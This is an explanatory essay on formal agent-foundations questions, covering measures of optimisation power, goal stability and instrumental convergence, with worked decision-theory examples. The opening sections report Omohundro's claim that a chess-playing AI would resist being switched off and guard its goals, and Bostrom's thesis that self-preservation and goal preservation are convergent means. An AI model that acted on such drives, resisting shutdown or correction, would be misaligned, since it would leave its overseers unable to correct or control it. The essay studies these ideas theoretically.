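# Optimisation power, goal stability and instrumental convergence as formal questions

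## The three questions and the tools used to ask them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices. The agent is usually a person but need not be, and since about 2008 philosophers and computer scientists have used the theory to reason about machines far more capable than any person. Three questions recur in that work. Can anyone measure how strongly an agent steers the world towards what it prefers? Will an agent that can change its own goals leave them as they are? Will agents with different goals behave alike because the same means serve all those goals? Writers on advanced AI often answer yes to the second and third questions informally, and assume that the strength in the first can be measured. The work of replacing these informal claims with definitions and theorems belongs mostly to a field called agent foundations.

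### Where the questions came from

The questions about goals surviving and about shared means both go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, protect themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. He expected it to guard its goals too, since it would judge any change to them by the goals it has now.

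Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own future behaviour, beliefs or goals. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent that it builds. An agent that can change its goals or build a successor has goal stability if it has no incentive to change those goals. Tiling is a related property of an agent's whole design. A design tiles if an agent with that design has no motive to replace it in its later selves or successors.

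The question about strength comes from two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed treating both minds and mindless processes such as natural selection as things that push the world towards outcomes high in some ranking. Optimisation power is how far they push it, compared with what would have happened without them. The idea is attractive partly because it lets people predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Somebody playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. Six weeks later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, tied the measure to Bayesian reasoning, arguing that a highly optimised result is strong evidence that an optimising process produced it. The terms have never been standardised. *Defining optimization*, a research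 note, says that no accepted formal definition of an optimising system exists. *Optimization* by Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations, reserves "optimisation power" for a rate, optimisation per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky meant a total.

Nick Bostrom gave the question about shared means its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to that. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because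 it suggests a felt urge, and an action such as filing a tax return can serve nearly everybody's ends without anyone feeling an urge to do it. He also warned that the thesis can be used to predict which means an agent will seek but not its particular actions, much as one might be unable to predict Deep Blue's individual moves.

The thesis leaves "wide range" undefined, and much depends on how it is defined. Tarsney (2025) found in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the best-known version of the claim, that power is useful for most goals, still lacked a satisfactory general formalisation, and tried to supply part of one.

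### Two doors

Suppose a host offers an agent a choice of two doors. The left door has a kettle behind it with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The right door has a bicycle behind it with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.5. The three possible outcomes are that the agent gets nothing, a kettle or a bicycle.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much. This agent ranks getting nothing lowest and the bicycle highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two usual requirements: the agent can compare any two options (completeness), and if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). The ordering alone doesn't settle which door to open, because the agent also needs a way to weigh a likely kettle against an even chance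 of a bicycle.

A utility function supplies it. It attaches a number to each outcome so that the agent's choices between gambles match their expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

On a scale where getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the bicycle has a utility of 10, the kettle's utility can be found from the gamble between the bicycle and nothing that the agent likes exactly as much as a kettle for certain. The Encyclopedia traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the bicycle is 0.6, the kettle's utility is 6. The left door is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the right door 0.5 × 10 = 5.0, so the agent opens the left. It is disputed whether rationality requires an agent's preferences to fit this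 pattern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that preferences fit it if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

The agent need not store these numbers anywhere, and they are not something it collects. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that different numbers can fit the same choices. Watching this agent open the left door shows only that the kettle is worth more than about 5.6 to it on a scale from 0 to 10. A system's goal-directedness is how far a goal explains or predicts its behaviour, and a system can be highly goal-directed while having little effect on the world.

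### What rescaling leaves alone

The choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Here are the same two doors under several sets of numbers.

| Change to the utilities | Nothing, kettle, bicycle | Left door | Right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 6, 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | Left |
| Multiply by 2 | 0, 12, 20 | 10.8 | 10.0 | Left |
| Add 3 | 3, 9, 13 | 8.4 | 8.0 | Left |
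| Divide by 10 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Left |
| Raise the bicycle alone to 12 | 0, 6, 12 | 5.4 | 6.0 | Right |

Replacing every utility u by a·u + b, with a greater than zero, doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility. Because the probabilities of an option add up to one, its expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b, so the options stay in the same order. (A negative a would reverse the order.) The last row keeps the ranking of the prizes but changes the relative size of the gaps between them, and the choice flips. A utility function therefore contains only the ranking of the prizes and the ratios between the gaps.

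This freedom constrains any formal answer to the three questions. For the question of strength, suppose the host would toss a coin for the door if the agent were absent. The default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did nothing or were absent, is then 0.30 for nothing, 0.45 for the kettle and 0.25 for the bicycle, with an expected utility of 5.2. By opening the left door, the agent gains 0.2 on the original scale, 0.4 on the doubled scale and 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, though the agent, doors and choice are the same. A raw gain in utility therefore cannot measure optimisation power. The same freedom affects goal stability, because an agent that doubles every entry in its utility function has not changed its goals.

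The freedom to rescale utilities is convenient for questions about many possible goals. Tarsney restricts all utilities to the range from 0 to 1 without losing generality, because he considers finitely many outcomes. But adding or averaging different utility functions requires a common scale, which has to come from something other than the agents' choices. Doubling one agent's utilities doesn't change its choices but doubles its weight in the average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that nothing in two agents' choices fixes a common unit between them.

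### Beliefs, policies and longer games

So far the agent has known the odds, but usually it has to work from beliefs. Suppose it thinks the host is either generous, and puts a bicycle behind the right door with probability 0.8 each day, or mean, and puts one there with probability 0.2. Before it sees anything, its prior gives each possibility one half, which yields the 0.5 used above.

Now the agent learns that yesterday's contestant opened the right door and found a bicycle. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Generous gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and mean gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The chance of a bicycle today is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the right door is worth 6.8 and the agent should switch to it. If yesterday's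 contestant had found nothing, the right door would be worth 3.2 and the agent should stay with the left.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation or history the agent may meet. With two possible observations and two doors there are four policies, and the agent can rank them before it hears any news, when both observations are equally likely:

- right after a bicycle, left after nothing: 6.1
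- always left: 5.4
- always right: 5.0
- left after a bicycle, right after nothing: 4.3

In ordinary problems, the best policy chosen in advance recommends what the agent would choose after updating. In some stranger problems, such as those where someone else has predicted the agent's response, the two choices differ. In these cases, updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the response that the agent's prior beliefs rate best, without first updating on the observation.

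The standard model for a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward for each state. The future depends only on the present state and action. In the door example, the agent starts in a hall with reward 0, picks a door, and lands in one of three states (holding nothing, a kettle or a bicycle), where it stays for good and collects 0, 6 or 10 at every step. If yesterday's result matters, the hall has to be split into two states, one for each thing the agent may have heard.

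*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this setting. Its policies assign an action to each state, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some discount rate γ below one. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. With γ = 1/2, having a kettle for ever from the next step onwards is worth 6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 6, so the two doors keep their old values of 5.4 and 5.0. Because the game never stops, adding 3 to the reward of every state adds 3/(1 − γ) = 6 to both values and leaves their order unchanged. If one door ended the game early, the addition would favour the door that let it continue.

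An MDP also restricts the agent's goal to maximising a discounted sum of rewards for individual states, which Tarsney regards as a fairly specific assumption. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent can assign any utilities to the final outcomes.

### Three meanings of "convergence"

The literature uses the word "convergence" for three different things. In instrumental convergence, the same means are useful for many different goals. For example, an agent might face two locked doors, with a kettle behind one and a bicycle behind the other. With a key from a nearby table it can take either prize, and without the key it goes home with nothing. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes without ties. The key helps in the four rankings that put the kettle or the bicycle first, and is useless in the two that put going home with nothing first. Most rankings therefore favour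 taking the key if all six count equally, but that assumption has to be defended. This kind of convergence involves no learning and need not happen over time. Turner and colleagues note similar ideas in biology, where flight evolved more than once, and in economics, where certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

Beliefs converge across learners because of evidence. Suppose one observer starts 90% sure that the host is generous and another starts 90% sure that he is mean, and both watch the right door for ten days, on eight of which it hides a bicycle. Each bicycle multiplies the odds on "generous" by four and each empty door divides them by four, so both observers multiply their odds by 4⁶ = 4,096. The first ends more than 99.99% sure that the host is generous, and the second about 99.8% sure. An observer who started with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. Two observers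 who now agree about the host may still want different prizes and open different doors.

Convergence can also mean that a learner's behaviour approaches the optimum. Omohundro meant something close to this when he said that self-improving systems would "converge on a particular architecture", that of a rational economic agent. Sound beliefs do not guarantee this kind of convergence. Suppose the host is in fact generous, so that the right door is worth 8, and the agent plays every day, cares only about that day's prize, and learns about the right door only by opening it. Under its even prior, the right door is worth 5.0 and the left door 5.4, so it opens the left door. This teaches it nothing about the right door, so it opens the left door again every day and never gets the better prize, even though it always follows Bayes' rule. An agent willing to give up a few kettles to look behind the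 right door would in time find out that it is better.

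## Measuring optimisation by how improbable the result was

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a preference ordering, a default distribution and the actual outcome. Because it doesn't use utilities, it avoids the problem of rescaling them.

### The calculation

Rank the outcomes from worst to best and find the one that happened. Add up the default probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome at least as good. Then take minus the logarithm to base 2:

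OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely by default, and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability of doing at least as well is 2/8 = 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the default probability, so at 20 bits it is about one in a million.

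Yudkowsky's *Optimization* counts outcomes when there are finitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, uses default probabilities even in that case. A commenter on the post showed why this matters using a ranking that puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and a vast number of ways of breaking them underneath. If every outcome counts equally, the top outcome gets an enormous score, even though it gets roughly zero under realistic default probabilities.

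When outcomes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a room would by default settle anywhere between 5 and 25 degrees, with equal probability across that range, and an agent wants it as close to 20 as possible. If the room ends up at 20.5 degrees, everything from 19.5 to 20.5 is at least as good. That interval covers one of the twenty degrees, so its probability is 1/20 and the score is about 4.3 bits. The calculation uses the whole interval because any exact temperature has probability zero, which would make the score infinite.

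An action may lead to several outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give it the expected score, weighting each outcome's bits by its probability under that action. The game with the two doors shows what this leaves out. With the host's coin toss as the default, the bicycle has a probability of 0.25 and scores 2 bits. A kettle or better has a default probability of 0.70, so the kettle scores 0.51 bits, and nothing scores 0. The expected scores are then:

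| Action | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| Open the right door | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Let the host toss a coin | 5.2 | 0.73 |

The agent prefers the left door, but opening it earns a lower score than the coin toss would have. This happens because a ranking doesn't record how close a kettle is to a bicycle in value. Measures that use the sizes of utilities try to fix this, but they have their own problems. The table also shows that the default has a positive expected score, so a score of about one bit is weak evidence that anything was steering the outcome.

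Scores on independent tasks add, because the default probabilities multiply. A machine that always brings an eight-state puzzle to its best state scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought it odd to call the machine stronger for having run twice, and suggested reserving the term "optimisation power" for the expected score of a single run.

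### Surprise and evidence

Yudkowsky interpreted the score as how much a result this good would surprise an observer who believed that no optimising process was present. On this basis, he claimed that a highly optimised result is strong evidence for an optimiser.

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the inference repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if some hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky's sum has the same form, because it includes the better outcomes that didn't happen. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the actual outcome, both with an optimiser and without one.

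The commenter's example supposes that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would therefore rule out an optimiser, even though it looks like good evidence for one because the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser is only 1/1,024. The result would still be strong evidence against an optimiser if one fell short of 100 bits one time in a million. A result between 10 and 11 bits would then have a probability of 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048 without an optimiser and at most one in a million with one, so seeing it would multiply the odds against an optimiser by at least 488.

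The commenter allowed that the inference might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose it is equally likely to land in each one-bit band from 0 to 100. A result between 10 and 11 bits then has probability 1/100 with an optimiser and 1/2,048 without, which multiplies the odds in favour of an optimiser by about 20, not 1,024. A result between 5 and 6 bits is slight evidence against an optimiser, since 1/100 is less than 1/64. Within the range, each further bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky's claim holds for large scores under this assumption, but it needs some assumption about how well optimisers usually do. Despite the objection, the score still describes how rare the result would have been by default.

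A proper comparison needs a model of how a goal-seeking system would behave. Laurent Orseau and colleagues built one in 2018. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they infer a probability that an observed system is an "agent" and not "just a device".

### When it is worth positing a goal

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent wants. Without that knowledge, an observer can easily produce high scores by choosing the preferences after seeing the result. If someone tosses a coin thirty times, writes down the sequence, and then claims that an agent wanted exactly that sequence, it scores 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson raised the general problem in a comment on *Optimization*. Unless something narrows down the possible preferences, any behaviour can count as optimising some preferences.

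Yudkowsky's answer was a compression test based on Minimum Message Length, a formal version of Occam's razor that prefers the explanation with the shortest total message. A sender first states a system's goal and how powerful the system is, then describes what happens, using fewer bits for whatever the receiver can now predict. Positing the goal is worthwhile only if the whole message is shorter than a description without the goal. A goal posited for the string of coin tosses fails this test, because naming the favoured string takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits. A goal usually has to help predict many outcomes before it shortens the message.

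A coin that always lands heads comes closer to counting as an optimiser, because one short statement predicts every toss. Yudkowsky excluded it by also requiring that there be no better description that leaves out goals. "The coin always lands heads" is as short as "the coin always wants to land heads" and predicts the same tosses, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. Goals become useful when an observer can't predict the steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final result, as with Deep Blue's wins at chess. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop normally requires working through every collision.

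An observer who has to infer the goal must use some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to work out its target, and some to estimate its power. Only successful predictions beyond that evidence count in favour of the hypothesis. But the observer may not need to know the final goal. Yudkowsky imagined somebody finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. That person could tell that the cables are very good at carrying current without knowing what the current is for.

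He said explicitly that the test depends more on what the observer knows than on the system's physics. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a collection of moving parts might not need the idea that people have goals. Similarly, Deep Blue could pass the test for a spectator but fail it for someone able to run its program ahead of the game.

### Where the default distribution comes from

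The scores in the door game depended on the host's coin. If the agent's absence meant that another contestant played instead, and that contestant always opened the right door, the bicycle would have a default probability of 0.5 and score 1 bit instead of 2. If nobody would have opened a door, the bicycle's default probability would be zero and its score would be infinite. The prize and the agent's ranking are the same in each case.

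Some formal work takes the default as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an optimiser by a starting distribution over states and a number k for its power. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. The starting distribution must give every state some probability, which would also prevent the infinite score above. This is enough for proving theorems, but scoring a real system also requires a way to determine the starting distribution.

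The example in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was a robot that tidies a room. Its builder gives a tidy room a probability of 1/2,048 without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Garrett Baker, a commenter, distrusted such measures because they seemed to imply that learning how an agent works makes its results less optimised. Someone who has read the robot's program would expect the room to be tidy. Nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so Baker argued that nothing would be an optimiser to that person.

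Alex Altair, who has worked on formal accounts of optimisation, replied that the score should measure how surprising the result would be to someone who assumes there is no optimiser. Knowing the robot's program doesn't change that, so the score is still 11 bits. But a builder who learns more about the room, and becomes surer that it would have stayed untidy without the robot, must give the robot a higher score.

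Baker's worry is harder to dismiss when applied to this knowledge of the room. If the builder knew exactly what would have happened without the robot, the default distribution would put all its probability on one outcome. Any better outcome would score infinitely many bits, and any other outcome would score zero. Only an observer who is unsure what would happen without the agent can get scores in between.

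Altair also argued that the number of bits measures how much optimisation happened but does not define optimisation, which he defined as a system's state moving up an ordering. He compared the figure to length, which measures an object but isn't what makes it an object. This reply works for whether the robot is optimising at all, since the room's move from untidy to tidy doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. It works less well for the size of the score. Two people who measure a table ought to get the same length, but a flatmate who had a 50% chance of tidying the room anyway would give the robot 1 bit. Another participant pressed this complaint and called working out the default distribution "the entire problem".

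One way to measure optimisation without relying on beliefs, also suggested in that discussion, is a controlled experiment that records what happens to the same messy room with and without the robot. This is practical for small scores. A score of 11 bits would take thousands of runs without the robot, because only about one in 2,048 would end with a tidy room. A score of 100 bits would take more than 10³⁰ runs.

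Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, describes a different difficulty in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). Suppose a friend is driving to the airport and an observer can't predict the turns. To measure the friend's optimisation power, Yudkowsky's method compares the arrival with what would happen if the friend turned at random at each junction. The observer's beliefs don't supply this comparison, because the observer thinks the friend is competent and so very likely to arrive on time, whatever the route. To make the comparison, the observer has to "forget" the friend's competence and keep every other belief fixed.

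People can often do this without trouble, but Demski suspected that an explicit procedure would need a way of detecting agents, so as to know what to forget. If so, the measure can be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one. Altair thought the forgetting less strange than Demski did, since people can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation. He also suggested averaging over all the courses the whole system could take, which removes the need to pick out the agent. That average still requires a probability for each course, which Altair accepted because he thinks optimisation only has meaning relative to some expectation. Demski agreed that people manage the forgetting in practice but doubted that there is a satisfying way to define it mathematically.

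Demski's own proposal replaces the artificial baseline with the observer's actual beliefs. An observer treats something as an agent pursuing a goal if, on learning its choice, the observer would make the same choice when pursuing that goal. A drawback is that the basic test gives only a yes or no, while Yudkowsky's measure gives a number. The test also has trouble with weak agents, since a strong chess player wouldn't copy a beginner's moves. Demski addresses this by judging the beginner from the standpoint of someone with less knowledge or computing power.

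### Power, effort and intelligence

Even with an agreed default, a system can score highly without doing anything clever. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Stuart Armstrong responded to this objection in the discussion of his post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He thought it failed if the measure is applied to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. For example, an AI that somebody will smash within a year scores zero if it is still searching when the year ends. But he conceded that the measure doesn't work for an algorithm in the abstract.

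The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard a problem is to solve. One reply to Armstrong compared finding the missing number in a sum with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. A calculator can do the sum, but nobody knows a fast general method for the formula. Yet both solutions get the same score if a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* found cases where the easier task gets the higher score. Only two strings of ten million bits have every bit the same, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings of that length encode a pleasant song, so producing a song scores less. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score about 1 bit at most, even if it destroys the coin and rebuilds the solar system to make sure.

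These cases separate power from effort. Power depends only on the result and the default. Effort is the work the search took, roughly the number of steps times the work per step, and it depends on the method. Yudkowsky deliberately kept power and effort apart. He replied that the uniform string seems trivial because a person sees the short program at once. A mind that could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it the harder of the two problems. He therefore thought that human judgements of how impressive a solution is should be built up from the simpler notion of optimisation power.

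He proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. On this measure evolution is stupid, even though it produced butterflies, because it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time. Memory and processing speed count as resources, so they can't themselves be measures of intelligence. A commenter on a 2012 rerun of the post noted that bits per second wouldn't work either, because the rate rises with clock speed and a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster.

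Dividing bits by resources used also has problems. Drawing N outcomes at random and keeping the best gives roughly log₂ N bits, about 10 from a thousand draws and about 20 from a million. The method is no more intelligent in the shorter search, but it yields 500 times more bits per draw. It is also unclear what counts as a resource. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argued that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else the agent wants. On this view, what counts as a resource depends on the agent's final goals, and efficiency matters only for intermediate goals.

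Yudkowsky added a further requirement, success across domains, and called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization". Hanson had asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve improbable goals. Another commenter imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can now steer the world further than Einstein could. Dividing by resources excludes the fool, provided the money counts as a resource. The cross-domain requirement excludes Deep Blue, which might be efficient at chess but can do nothing else. A numerical version of that requirement must also specify which domains count and how to weight them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence does this by averaging an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted by a prior.

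## Measures that use utilities, and what they cannot all satisfy

In the game with the two doors, the agent's preferred door gave fewer expected bits than a coin toss. The same reversal occurs in a simpler case, where three outcomes are equally likely by default and the agent gives them utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst and the best.

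| | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 |

The middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits and the best scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The action that improves on the default scores lower than the default, and the action that makes things worse scores higher. The middle outcome lies three quarters of the way from worst to best in utility, but only 37% of the way in bits.

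Alex Altair made a related complaint in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). Suppose two processes each reach an outcome that had a one-in-ten chance of being equalled or beaten by default, so both score 3.3 bits. If the better outcomes were only slightly better for the first process but vastly better for the second, the second missed out on much more, and the score doesn't reflect this.

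Yudkowsky had already suggested a partial remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If the observer knows the utility function, they can rank plans by expected utility and calculate how unlikely a random plan is to do as well. The certain 3 then correctly ranks above the gamble. But the observer now needs a probability distribution over plans, and adding a thousand useless plans makes every good plan look more impressive.

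### Early repairs

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a different repair in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They measured each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards, then took the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but the measure handles the example badly. The worst outcome counts as zero, so outcomes at least as good as the middle one supply all the default expected utility. The middle outcome therefore scores zero, even if it is almost as good as the best.

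The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Getting the best of the three outcomes scores 0.81 bits, but adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score to 1.58 bits. As the added outcome gets worse, the score tends towards Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were wrong to say that such an addition could make their formula's score arbitrarily low, but right that an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it.

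Altair's own proposal in 2012 was a rate, the power exerted at each moment. He wanted it to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant positive rate to make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimisation processes can use what they gain to improve themselves. This led him to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size:

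OP = EU′ / |EU|

An agent whose expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 per second has a power of 0.1. Adding 90 to all its utilities doesn't change its choices but cuts its power to 0.01. Altair saw the problem and suggested that utility might have a natural zero, since a process with no resources can't do anything. That would base the zero on something other than the agent's preferences, and it fits some goals badly. For an agent that wants to give everything away, having no resources might be the best outcome.

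One commenter on the post rejected the demand for exponential growth and thought the plain change in expected utility was good enough. Another suggested taking the difference between the chosen option's utility and the average utility of all the agent's options, then dividing it by the standard deviation of those utilities, so that the result doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive and criticised the discussion for ignoring computational complexity, the theory of how much computation a problem requires.

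### Maximising utility as shortening a description

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, found a way to express utility maximisation itself in bits. The idea comes from data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that are likely under some model, so that a state with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Wentworth chooses a model that gives high probability to the states the agent wants, whether or not anyone expects them:

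q(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Describing state x then takes log₂ Z − α·u(x) bits, and the average over an action's possible outcomes is log₂ Z − α·EU, where EU is the action's expected utility. Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description of its outcomes.

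With α = 1, the three outcomes in the example take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The certain 3 takes 1.64 bits and the gamble averages 2.64, so the actions are now in the right order. However, the one-bit gap is just the one-unit gap in expected utility. Doubling the agent's utilities changes none of its choices but widens the gap to two bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the translation is exact but is not a way to measure optimisation power. Wentworth himself had noted that α can be chosen freely.

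He thought the translation was useful for another reason. It splits the average description length into two parts. One is the entropy of the results, meaning how unpredictable they are. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P using a code designed for Q. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, and it usually differs from D(Q‖P). An expected utility maximiser can therefore be described as making the world both more predictable and more like its model q. But how much each of these contributes also depends on α. With α = 1, the certain 3 and the gamble are equally far from the model, at 1.64 bits each, and the gamble loses only because it is less predictable. With α = 2, the gamble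 is also one bit further from the model than the certain 3.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to calling this compression. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them, moving the world into the states it likes only reduces the number of bits needed to pick out a state from 100 to 99.58, however much the agent cares. The commenter is right about the size of the target, but Wentworth's code lengths depend on utility instead. Each liked state has a description shorter than each disliked one by α times the difference in utility, whether the liked states are common or rare.

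### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped proposing formulas and wrote down what a good one should satisfy. The score depends on the default distribution, the distribution that the action produces, and the utility function. They had six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: a small change in any of the three changes the score only slightly.
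2. Invariance to scale: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Invariance to translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for no gain: an action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if a coin decides between two actions, the score is the corresponding average of their scores.

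The last formal requirement comes from information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should offer insights that are hard to get directly from expected utility, as Shannon's information does for probability.

Yudkowsky's measure meets requirements 2, 3 and 6. The opening example shows that it fails 4 and 5. It fails continuity because raising the middle outcome's utility from 3 to 3.999 leaves the best outcome's score at 1.58 bits, but raising it to 4 drops the score to 0.58 bits.

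Their Proposition 1 says which measures meet all six. The proof starts by giving each outcome x the score v(x) of an action that leads to x for certain. By convex-linearity, the score of any other action is the average of v over its possible outcomes, so v works like a utility function. By strict monotonicity, v puts all gambles in the same order as u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two such functions can differ only in zero and unit, so v = s·u + t for some positive s. The default must score zero, which fixes t at −s times the default's expected utility. This leaves:

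OP = s × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default)

To satisfy the two invariance requirements, s must halve when the utilities double and stay the same when someone adds a constant to them. Continuity requires s to vary smoothly. Any formula of this kind meets all six requirements, provided we leave out agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. (Shrinking an agent's utilities towards a constant doesn't change its scores, but at the constant itself every score would have to jump to zero.)

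So the six requirements are compatible, and they leave only the unit to choose. Dividing the gain by the gap between the best and worst utilities gives the certain 3 a score of 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. This is sensible but adds nothing to expected utility, so the paper treats it as failing the seventh requirement. The score also depends on impossible outcomes, and adding one with a utility of −996 cuts the score of the certain 3 to 0.0007. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default avoids this, giving 0.39 and −0.20, but the score becomes very large as the default approaches certainty. The paper leaves open whether some cleverer choice of unit could be interesting.

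A commenter questioned requirements 4 and 5 instead. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, but if it brings in less money, these requirements give an agent that only wants money a lower score for it. The reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Anyone who wants to measure difficulty should reject both requirements, and the proof then no longer holds.

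### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The optimisation achieved is the smallest disturbance that would have produced at least as much expected utility. Using KL divergence for the disturbance, the score of an improvement is:

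OP = the minimum of D(default‖p′), over all distributions p′ with at least the action's expected utility

Suppose a good outcome has a default probability of 50% and an agent raises it to 90%. The distribution closest to the default that does at least as well gives the good outcome a probability of exactly 90%, so the score is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

In the example with three outcomes, the agent gets the middle one for certain, which means ruling out the other two. A much smaller change from the default would give the same expected utility of 3, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes. That distribution is only 0.14 bits from the default, so the agent scores 0.14. The rest of the disturbance wasn't needed to reach that expected utility. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest disturbance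 that would restore expected utility to its default level. The even gamble scores −0.02, so the measure ranks the two actions correctly and gives each score the right sign.

The problem arises when the good outcome is nearly certain. The table shows what happens as the agent makes that outcome more reliable, and what would happen if the two distributions in the divergence were swapped.

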